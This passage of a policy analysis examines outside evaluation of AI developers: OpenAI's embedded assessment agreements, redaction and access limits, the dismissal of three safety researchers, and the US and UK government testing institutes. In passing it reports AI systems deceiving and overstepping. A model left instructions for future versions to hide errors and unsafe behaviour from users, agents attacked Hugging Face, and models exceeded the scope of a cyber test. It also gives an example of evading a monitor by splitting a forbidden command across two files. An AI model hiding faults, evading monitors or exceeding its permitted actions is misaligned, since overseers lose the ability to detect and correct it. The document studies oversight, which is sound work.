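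The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system covered a narrower subject in more depth. The two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood, could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. CNA reports that OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them company devices, which never left the premises. In a 61-page internal report, they described the weaknesses they found, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

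Neither review fits a single assurance level. The Hugging Face team saw the kind of incident records that Brundage and colleagues associate with AAL-2, but it had six days, which is short even for AAL-1. The pilot researchers saw source code, but only for one system and within a three-week period. Both groups needed OpenAI's permission to go back and check something.

### Closeness and detachment

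Evaluators who spend time inside a company ask better questions. Before their third visit to OpenAI, the Hugging Face team thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a phase of a joint project. They then learned that it was part of an agent's name, usually an agent that had organised much of the work. A team reading the same messages from outside might have published the mistake.

Evaluators who work beside a company's engineers for months may come to like them, adopt their assumptions and stop noticing what a newcomer would find odd. Auditors call this the familiarity threat. An evaluator who works elsewhere avoids this threat but may not know which records exist, and so may not know what to ask for.

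The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has handled this tension for decades. It normally stations at least two full-time resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. They are federal employees, and the plant's owner cannot choose them or send them away. The industry pays most of the NRC's costs, but through compulsory fees.

NRC regulations require the operator to give inspectors office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to security and safety checks. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC has normally limited a resident inspector's stay at one plant to seven years, and it also sends specialists from its regional offices to carry out further inspections.

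Amodei proposed giving embedded evaluators "employee-like" access, which is almost the same as a resident inspector's. The difference is that an inspector has a legal right to enter, while a private evaluator enters under a contract that the company can let lapse. Rotating evaluators serves little purpose when a review lasts six days or three weeks. It would start to matter if evaluators stayed for years, as the lead auditor would at AAL-3. The evaluation organisation could then replace individual evaluators but stay on itself, so that it did not lose everything it had learned about the company.

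A right of entry does not guarantee good inspection. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had resident inspectors at the plant, and the owner could not have expelled them. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had let the plant keep running for some weeks before a shutdown for inspection, partly because it was concerned about the owner's finances.

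AI evaluators could adopt the division of labour without waiting for a law. An embedded team could gather the evidence, and colleagues who had never worked at the company could challenge the conclusions before the report went out. That would cost more, and the company would have to let more people see its confidential records.

### Why an invitation works as pressure

Even an evaluator who takes no fee may want to be invited back. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR wrote that its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction were affected by its need for good relations with companies and by the risk of discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. METR stood by its substantive claims, and nothing in the footnote shows that a finding changed. The motive was partly public-spirited, since the public loses if companies stop admitting investigators.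 That makes the pressure harder to resist, because an evaluator can soften a sentence and believe that it is serving safety.

An invented example shows how large the incentive might be. Suppose that future engagements with a company are worth $2 million to an evaluator, in fees or in research that it could not do otherwise. After a favourable report, the company has a 90% chance of inviting the evaluator back, so the expected value of that future work is $1.8 million. After an adverse report the chance is 50% and the expected value is $1 million. Candour therefore costs the evaluator $0.8 million in expectation:

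cost of candour = value of future work × (chance of return after a favourable report − chance after an adverse one).

The pressure on an evaluator depends on how much a critical report, compared with a favorable one, lowers its chance of being invited back. A company that always invites evaluators back, or never does, exerts no pressure of this kind.

| Arrangement | Future work at risk | Chance of return: favourable report | Chance of return: adverse report | Expected cost of candour |
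|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company, free to choose | $2 million | 90% | 50% | $0.8 million |
| Four companies worth $0.5 million each; only the one under review reacts | $0.5 million | 90% | 50% | $0.2 million |
| Four such companies, all reacting alike | $2 million | 90% | 50% | $0.8 million |
| One company, bound by contract for half the work | $1 million | 90% | 50% | $0.4 million |
| A legal right of access | $2 million | 100% | 100% | Nothing |

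Having several clients helps only if they do not all dislike the same things. Competitors may be happy to see a rival criticised, but every developer might avoid an evaluator known for finding fault. There are also few frontier developers to spread the risk across. The companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues mention that other professions treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a possible threat to independence. An evaluator that earned its fees equally from four developers would get 25% from each.

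A fixed term protects an evaluator only if the company cannot end it early. Even then, the pressure to please the company returns as renewal approaches. A non-renewable term would remove that pressure, but the evaluator would have to leave just when it had become familiar with the company's systems.

An evaluator with a legal right of access need not fear exclusion, but a resentful company could still answer questions slowly or send its least helpful staff. If that reduced the value of future visits by a tenth, candour would again cost the evaluator $0.2 million. The evaluator would also still depend on whoever appointed it.

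Nobody has measured how likely an evaluator is to be invited back after a critical review. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November despite the two critical reviews that summer, which is some evidence that a critical evaluator can keep its access. However, Altman had publicly promised embedded evaluators in September, so dropping the best-known one would have attracted attention. A less prominent evaluator might not have the same protection.

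Companies would find it harder to punish evaluators quietly if the public knew when a company had refused or ended an evaluator's access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without a good reason, as financial auditors may do when they cannot get the evidence they need. An evaluator can report such a conclusion only if its contract lets it disclose the refusal.

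### Safe harbours for outside researchers

Many researchers test public models without an invitation. The company has less access to withdraw from them, but it can suspend their accounts or threaten to sue them for breaking its terms of service. Those terms often forbid trying to defeat a model's safeguards, which a safety researcher may need to do.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action against good-faith research that followed its rules for disclosing flaws. Under the technical one, it would not suspend the accounts of people doing such research. Brundage and colleagues want both policymakers and developers to provide safe harbours, but only for researchers and auditors who follow established good practice. Without this condition,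 people looking for help with a cyberattack could claim to be doing research, and a careless auditor could escape liability for real damage.

A company can withdraw a promise not to punish researchers, so legal protection would be more dependable. But such a law would only protect researchers when they use what they can already access. It would not give them a right to see unreleased models or internal records, or give an invited evaluator a right to be invited again.

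### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also put pressure on employees who talk to evaluators. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making its models follow human intentions. Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni said he had also worked on investigating the attack.

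OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a public statement on 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders said an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in an open letter. The statement, as quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, does not specify the breach. The research leaders denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

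Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak said OpenAI had told him that the reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. He replied that "talking to METR was my job". In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real cause was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think.

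Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT staff to remove her access afterwards. But she also warned colleagues that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups.

The public record does not establish what information any of them mishandled, whether Balesni or Korbak gave METR anything that OpenAI's agreement with METR did not allow, or whether OpenAI would have dismissed other staff for the same conduct. METR declined to comment. OpenAI may have good reasons for silence, since describing the information could disclose it and employment matters are usually private. The dismissed employees have an obvious interest in how the public sees the episode. It would be wrong to treat the case as proven retaliation or a proven leak.

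Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the affair as an excuse to cut ties with METR. The November agreement counts against that fear, but it does not explain the dismissals or specify what current employees may safely say to METR's researchers when they arrive. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI "to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls the quality of those rules a key early test. Clear rules would help even if every dismissal was justified, because an employee who is unsure of the limits will probably say less than the rules allow.

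Workers at nuclear plants have stronger protection. The Energy Reorganization Act forbids employers to punish them for taking safety concerns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A dismissed worker can complain to the Labor Department. If the worker shows that raising the concern contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. A similar rule for AI would have to cover conversations with private evaluators as well as government inspectors. A company could still dismiss someone for leaking trade secrets, but it would have to present its evidence to an official who could examine it in confidence.

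## Who sets the scope and controls the report

An evaluator can have deep access to a company's systems and still use it only to answer a question that the company chose. After OpenAI announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations would assess it from the inside, much of the argument was about who had chosen what.

### Five decisions in any review

In any review, somebody decides which question to ask, how to answer it, which results would be worrying, who may publish what, and who must act on the findings. An evaluator may control one of these decisions and none of the others, so a promise of independence means little unless readers know which decisions it covers.

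A company can shape the method without choosing the tests, because it decides how long evaluators stay and how much computing power they get. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, later wrote that the outputs of the AI agents the investigators had relied on were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

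Companies usually set the threshold for a worrying result in their own safety policies. Evaluators can still disagree with a company about whether a model has crossed it, as METR did over Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Even when everyone accepts a finding, someone must act on it and someone must check the result. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of requests, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But UK AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI therefore decided that its own fix was good enough for release without confirmation from UK AISI.

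The choice of question can mislead readers even when every sentence in a report is true. Suppose a company's customers use a model for short tasks, while the company's researchers let the same model work overnight with access to internal code. The company asks an outside evaluator how often the model tries to evade monitoring in customers' tasks. The evaluator picks the tasks, runs 5,000 of them, finds two attempts, and reports a rate of 0.04% without anyone editing the report. If the evaluator had tested the overnight work, it would have found attempts in 3% of tasks. The report may even include the words "in customer use", but a reader who remembers only the number will think the model hardly ever tries to evade monitoring.

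### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. They assess models during training and internal use. The assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to the post as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training). The four agreements differ a good deal.

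| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | What is happening inside models as they train, and how can OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour? | How did a model misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did existing tests and monitors miss? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment tests? |
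| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | None reported | None reported; the first phase covers one training run | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses on its own platform | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from the chosen run | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, safety documents, approved staff |
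| Main audience | The public and OpenAI | OpenAI's own researchers | The public and OpenAI | The public and OpenAI |
| Redaction | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may remove confidential information | OpenAI may remove confidential information | OpenAI may remove confidential information |
| Publication | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | Findings as the work goes on | Findings after redaction | Findings after redaction, but no results on internal-only models |

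METR seems to have the most control over method. OpenAI chose the reinforcement learning run, but it chose its largest, which is not an easy target. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and it can teach the model to cheat if cheating earns the reward. Within the run, METR would set its own priorities and adjust its searches and experiments as it learned more.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed in October. In that proposal, METR said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, Mother Jones reports. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another study of OpenAI's monitoring, broader than the summer's pilot, but have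 not yet settled its scope.

Apollo will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or later models, aligned and under control. OpenAI has already seen behaviour close to this during training, when GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team plans to ask whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before on training meant to prevent scheming, so it knows where to look but may also be judging techniques it helped to test.

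OpenAI words the same four questions as claims for Apollo to assess. One is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". A single confirmed attempt would refute it, so the threshold is strict. But Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, UA.News reports. Suppose that Apollo examined 3,000 internal sessions chosen at random, could recognise every attempt, and found none. Statisticians' "rule of three" puts the highest plausible rate, with 95% confidence, at about

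3 / number of sessions examined = 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%.

If OpenAI ran a million such sessions, there could still have been about 1,000 attempts. The result would also provide no evidence about models or months that the agreement left out.

The restriction on Transluce may matter most to the public. Transluce can test unreleased models, but Mowshowitz writes that it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. Transluce's report could therefore show that OpenAI's tests work well on public models but leave out how well they work on the models most like the one used in the attack.

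Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI resembles consulting more than review. OpenAI calls its own researchers the "primary audience", and they will use the findings to make improvements. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work is no less useful to OpenAI's engineers for these reasons, but calling it an independent assessment overstates how much it acts as a check on the company.

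### What Apollo may repeat from employees

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the team, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR. Mother Jones reports that Transluce, too, may talk only to researchers OpenAI has approved in advance, and that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams.

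Apollo may publish a finding from these conversations only if it has its own evidence or OpenAI confirms the finding in a formal statement, called an attestation. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor stopped working for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring logs, it can report the failure. If the weekend falls outside the period Apollo is allowed to examine, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI might confirm the failure, show that the engineer was mistaken, or decline to answer.

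This rule is sensible because employees misremember things and repeat gossip, and a company should have a chance to correct an error before it appears in print. An attestation also puts the company on record, so a false one could seriously harm it if the logs came out later. But a request for attestation reveals what somebody has told Apollo. When only a few employees may speak to the team, OpenAI could often guess who it was. Staff may be especially careful after the October dismissals.

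The limits on who may talk to Apollo are harder to defend. An employee who thinks a manager is hiding a safety problem can't raise it with Apollo's team without the company's involvement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". The employees OpenAI has not thought to approve may be the most useful for this. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, but they can ask only for people they already know are important.

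The attestation rule already stops Apollo from publishing unconfirmed remarks, so OpenAI could let any employee approach Apollo's team and still control what becomes public. OpenAI would have to trust Apollo to keep more secrets, but it already trusts Apollo with training data and unreleased models. OpenAI could also bar conversations about matters unrelated to safety, such as customers or pricing.

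### How the terms compare with Altman's pledge

In September Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators with "employee-like access". But the assessors need approval for each employee they talk to, which few employees need to talk to colleagues about their work. Von Arx pointed out that the assessors also have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thought only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. That fits OpenAI's descriptions, which mention researchers who can provide context for two assessors, Apollo and Transluce.

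Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but calls the access "nothing like employee level". He objects most to the choice of questions, since none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main job Amodei had proposed for embedded evaluators. This seems a more serious shortfall than the lack of access to Slack, because interviews and documents can partly make up for missing Slack messages, but evaluators have no reason to look at safety commitments if nobody has asked them to.

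The former OpenAI researchers who lost their jobs in October also objected. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company, he saw outside evaluators bargaining for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the talks were happening when Altman had already promised more, and nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak wrote on X that embedded auditing would fail if auditors were "hired to do a specific job". All three believed the arrangement would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

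They have an obvious grievance against OpenAI, and Mother Jones has a conflict of interest too, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright. But the assessors themselves have said similar things. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, partly because many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as how it responds when a model behaves worryingly. Apollo called the November pilot an ambitious first step, which suggests it did not think the terms met that standard.

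By December Apollo was complaining more openly, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. The article quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Transluce, too, said that it had less access than employees.

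OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to "key, relevant and timely safety claims". OpenAI is right about the lack of standards, and starting small is reasonable for a company that has never had outside teams working with its training systems for months. The planned second phase with Transluce partly supports OpenAI's promise, because it would include more models and information on how test results affect release decisions.

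However, the lack of a standard does not explain why the access fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI knows what its employees can see and whom they can talk to, so it could have defined "employee-like" without an industry standard. Drafts of a standard were also available, including METR's proposal and the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter. OpenAI could have said it would reach the promised level in stages and given a date for each. According to Mowshowitz, it instead linked the assessments to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. OpenAI may therefore be keeping the promise it made in the accord while falling short of Altman's.

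### Anthropic's version

Anthropic made its pledge first, but TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* suggested that OpenAI was the first to act on it. That is doubtful because Anthropic had already chosen Accenture in September.

The terms are hard to compare fully because much less is publicly known about which questions Accenture may ask, whom it may interview, and what Anthropic may remove from the report. OpenAI seems to have been more open on these points, which is partly why critics have been able to attack its terms in detail.

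METR's autumn study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is a better comparison with OpenAI's agreements. It addressed a question about the whole company, which none of the four assessments at OpenAI does. An Anthropic co-founder vouched that METR was free to reach its own conclusions, but that does not establish who decided which staff and records METR could use. The study also does not show what Anthropic will allow Accenture to do.

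### Why companies want a part in the design

Companies have good reasons to want to help design reviews. Their staff know how a model was trained, where it has failed before and which safeguards are new. An outsider without this knowledge may spend weeks rediscovering a known fault and miss a worse one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends giving testers who attack a model's safeguards a list of known weaknesses so they don't waste effort. Evaluators may also need a company's exact prompts and scoring rules to repeat its tests.

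Early cooperation can also improve the tests. The Forum says that a review of test methods is most valuable while the company can still change the design. For example, a reviewer might point out that a hacking exercise measures skill at puzzles rather than at real attacks. Reviews of a safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough to use, benefit when both sides can repeatedly ask each other for clarification. When evaluators find a fault early, the company can fix it before anyone gets hurt, as OpenAI did after METR and Redwood's pilot. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments "protect against blind spots".

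Companies also have security reasons to restrict information. Evaluators may handle a version of a model with few safeguards, which a thief could use to plan attacks. A detailed description of a monitoring system would help anyone trying to get around it. The Forum therefore wants assessors to show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive it, and wants companies to provide only the information necessary.

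Companies also worry about bad evaluations. According to the Forum, outside methods vary in quality, and few people combine skill at testing models with deep knowledge of a subject. A careless tester could cause alarm about a harmless model or reassure people about a dangerous one. OpenAI addressed part of this problem in a May 2026 playbook on third-party evaluations. It asked evaluators to explain how their harness, the software that runs a model and gives it tools, affected the result, and to report the tools, budgets and settings they used, according to Blockchain News. If a company sets the budget, evaluators should disclose that too, because a model that fails a task on a small budget might succeed on a larger one.

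How involved the company should be depends on the purpose of the review. In what the Forum's report calls confirmatory assessments, outsiders check the developer's own tests and reasoning, so the developer has already set much of the question and method. Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests is a good example. In what the Forum calls supplementation, outside experts contribute skills to a developer's internal work, much as Goodfire will do. But when assessors test whether a safety claim is robust, the Forum says they typically use methods "developed and selected at the discretion of the assessor". METR's search of the training run fits that description.

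Even the industry's own association lets outside evaluators choose their methods when their job is to challenge a company's conclusions. This is hard to reconcile with its rule that evaluators receive only the minimum necessary information. Evaluators who choose their methods as they go cannot list everything they will need at the start, and the company can refuse later requests as unnecessary. For example, according to TecnoAndroid, John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, said that only access to material such as training data and test logs could show whether developers had trained a model to do well on a test of resistance to shutdown. A company that had done this would have a strong reason to call those records unnecessary.

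### Consultation or veto

An invented example shows why advice from a company can make a review better while a veto makes it worse. Suppose that there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that the flaw, if it exists, lies in one of ten areas. Evaluators have time to examine three areas and always find the flaw if they look in the right one. After a clean report, the chance that the model still has a flaw is

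P(flaw | clean) = 0.5m / (0.5 + 0.5m),

where *m* is the chance that the evaluators missed the right area, given that there is a flaw.

If the evaluators choose three areas at random, *m* is 70%, and a clean report lowers the estimated risk from 50% to 41%. If the company honestly suggests the three areas that worry it most, and has a 60% chance of including the right one, *m* falls to 40% and the estimate falls to 29%. But if the company knows where the flaw is and can keep evaluators away from it, *m* is 100%, and the estimate stays at 50% even after a clean report.

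Evaluators can get most of the benefit of the company's advice without depending on its honesty. They could test the three areas the company suggests and two more chosen at random from the other seven. A clean report would then lower the risk to 22% if the suggestions were honest, and still lower it to 42% if the company had deliberately suggested three safe areas. Testing the two extra areas takes time, but it protects readers against a company that steers its evaluators.

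Evaluators have reason to consult a company about an evaluation's question and method because the company knows its own risks. That knowledge doesn't justify a veto, since an evaluator can listen to the advice and still investigate something else. Complaints about quality don't justify a veto either. A company that thinks a method is poor can explain why, and the evaluator can publish the objection beside the result so that readers can judge it themselves or ask another expert.

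For security reasons, a company should be able to veto particular actions by an evaluator, such as running a test that might let a dangerous model onto the internet or taking model weights home. After the incidents of July 2026, these concerns should be taken seriously. But the veto need not extend to the question the evaluator is trying to answer. If OpenAI thinks a test on its live systems is too dangerous, for example, METR could run it in a sealed copy or watch OpenAI's staff run it. If neither is possible, METR should report that the question remains open.

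Trade secrets can justify limits on copying, on later jobs at rival companies and on what the evaluator publishes. They are a weaker reason to deny an evaluator access altogether, particularly if the evaluator already works on the company's own devices. The hardest cases involve information that is valuable even if the evaluator only remembers it, such as an unpublished training method. A company might reasonably show that method to one vetted evaluator instead of six, but it shouldn't be able to exclude a whole training run from review because the run contains one secret.

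A company can also begin approving team members for security reasons and end up using that power to control the review. OpenAI, for example, has good reason to reject someone who has just taken a job with a rival. But it could also reject the evaluator who asked the most awkward questions last time, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason applied. To limit this, the company could give its reason to the evaluation organisation, which would then choose the replacement and report how many people the company had rejected.

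The company has to agree to the amount of staff time and computing power it provides, which gives it power over the evaluator's methods even without a formal veto. A rule requiring the parties to settle these amounts before they discuss which model to test would make it harder for the company to withhold resources from awkward questions.

Companies may want to fix faults before they become public, which is a reason to allow a limited delay rather than a veto. Security researchers often give a software company some weeks to repair a flaw before they describe it publicly. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments also include responsible disclosure periods. The delay should end on a set date rather than when the company says the fault is fixed, because some faults have no known fix. After that date, the evaluator should be free to report at least that the fault exists, leaving out any details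 that would still help an attacker.

### Redactions, and how to report them

Suppose evaluators find that a monitor misses a forbidden command whenever an agent splits it between two files, and that this happened in 12% of their tests. Until OpenAI repairs the monitor, an agent or an outside attacker could exploit the flaw, so OpenAI has a good reason to ask the evaluators to remove the description of it from their report. The 12% figure would not help anyone exploit the flaw, so a company that asks evaluators to remove it as well is protecting its reputation, whatever reason it gives.

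Readers can judge a redaction by asking whether the company would remove the same kind of detail from a favorable report. For example, OpenAI often publishes how well its safeguards perform. If it published success rates and then redacted a comparable failure rate as confidential, its claim of confidentiality would be hard to believe.

Apollo says OpenAI cannot request a redaction solely because a finding is unfavourable. That is a real protection, but OpenAI can still request one if it has another reason. Most serious flaws in a safeguard are both embarrassing and useful to an attacker, so a company can usually cite security as a reason to remove them from a report. Intellectual property is an even broader reason, because a company can describe almost anything about how it trains a model that way. OpenAI's protocols include a process for resolving disputes. If OpenAI makes the final decision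 in that process, Apollo can object to a bad redaction but cannot prevent it.

Redacting evidence is less harmful than redacting a conclusion, but it still makes readers rely on the evaluator's reputation. Apollo, for example, might be allowed to write that a safeguard is weak but not to show how it knows. Another qualified evaluator could read the full version under the same confidentiality rules and state publicly whether the redactions had changed the overall impression the report gives. The company would have to trust one more evaluator with its secrets, but it would not have to publish them.

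Apollo has also secured what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. It can say that OpenAI removed something and how the removal affects its conclusions. METR and Redwood lacked these rights in the summer pilot, so readers of the pilot's summary could not know whether the evaluators had never studied a missing topic or OpenAI had removed it.

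A notice that "some information is confidential" is too vague to be useful. An evaluator can mark the place of each deletion, give its approximate length and the company's stated reason, and say whether it agreed. It can also list the records and interviews that it requested and did not get. If the missing material matters to the verdict, the evaluator should limit the verdict to what it could assess. For example, an evaluator that couldn't see the monitoring records for March could write "we found no evasion in January and February, and could not assess March", but should not write "we found no evasion" without that limit.

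A company's refusal to confirm a remark is stronger evidence that the remark is damaging if the company rarely refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose evaluators ask a company to confirm 100 remarks by employees, 20 of which would damage it. The company declines to confirm 12 of the damaging remarks and only 4 of the 80 harmless ones, so there is a 75% chance that any remark it declined to confirm is damaging. If it routinely refused to confirm half of the harmless remarks, that chance would drop to about 23%, although the company would be hiding just as much. A company can therefore make its refusals less informative by refusing often and giving the same vague reason each time. Evaluators can counter this by publishing the number of requests and refusals, and the reasons given.

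## Government evaluators that rely on industry expertise

CAISI and UK AISI are government institutes with a public mandate instead of clients. Taxpayers fund them, so a company that dislikes their reports cannot cut their budgets. They still depend on developers for access, which developers grant by agreement, and for expertise, because many of the people who can evaluate models learned to do so at those companies.

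### CAISI's agreements with five companies

MeriTalk reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made their first agreements with CAISI in August 2024. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and announced that it had renegotiated the two older ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover evaluations before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. Developers often supply versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards so CAISI can measure what the model can do. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

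All five companies take part voluntarily, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out. A company can therefore withhold a model or offer less access than CAISI wants. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing time, no right to see internal records, and no duty to delay a release after a bad result. One stated aim is "voluntary product improvements", which leaves the company to decide what to fix.

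The announcement also contains no promise to publish results. CAISI used to publish some of its assessments, but the White House halted its public reports in June 2026. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried in Hindustan Times, reports that officials had already told CAISI to take down the May announcement. The public therefore knows that the five companies submit models for testing but learns little about the results.

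CAISI's mandate also gives it a reason to be lenient with AI companies, even though none of them pays its staff. The Commerce Department has made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, research and best practice, so it needs companies to keep talking to it.

OpenAI has lobbied for CAISI to have more money and responsibility. The company may value competent testers who find real flaws. It may also prefer a familiar civilian office that relies on agreements over a security agency that might delay a release. Either motive would explain the lobbying, so industry support is weak evidence about whether CAISI is strict.

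CAISI also receives only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Donors committed seven times CAISI's annual budget to METR in six months. An evaluator that can build less for itself depends more on the company's engineers to set up models and tools, and loses more if they stop helping.

### UK AISI's money, staff and rules

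UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. In the institute's founding paper, published that November, the government promised to keep annual funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. This commitment is longer than most evaluators have, although a later government could break it. If UK AISI's budget is eight times CAISI's, it is now about $80 million a year.

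The institute has spent some of this money on hiring from the companies it tests. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. In 2025 the institute advertised technical jobs paying up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but well below what a leading AI company can pay a senior researcher.

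The institute's staff are civil servants, so the general rules on conflicts of interest apply to them. Under the Civil Service Management Code, they must declare any shares or business interests that they or their immediate family hold and that their official position would let them further. The department can then tell them to sell. Officials who leave may need permission to take a new job, for up to two years if they were in the most senior grades and usually for one year if they were in lower grades.

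These rules are stricter than AEF-1 about shares and future jobs, because a department can forbid what AEF-1 would only require an evaluator to disclose. They are less specific about past jobs. A researcher who joins from OpenAI with no shares has nothing to declare under the rule on investments. Her managers must decide under the general duty of impartiality whether she may test OpenAI's next model, and outsiders rarely learn what they decide.

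Ian Hogarth, the first chair of the taskforce, was an investor with a stake in Anthropic. The government announced that he had agreed to give up his holdings in companies that build foundation models or tools for making them safe. The announcement let the public judge that remedy, but the public cannot judge any remedies for most of the institute's staff.

According to its founding paper, the institute would not be a regulator, and its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe", because the available techniques might not justify that conclusion. Developers give the institute access voluntarily and decide for themselves when to release their models. OpenAI did not give it a proper chance to test the final safeguards of GPT-5.5, and the institute had no power to require one.

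UK AISI has nevertheless given companies unwelcome news. On 3 August 2026, it told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had in some cases gone beyond the scope of a cyber evaluation that began on 25 July. OpenAI then described the incident publicly. An evaluator with only voluntary access can evidently report an embarrassing result, at least when the company is already under scrutiny for similar incidents.

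### Finding flaws and judging the repairs

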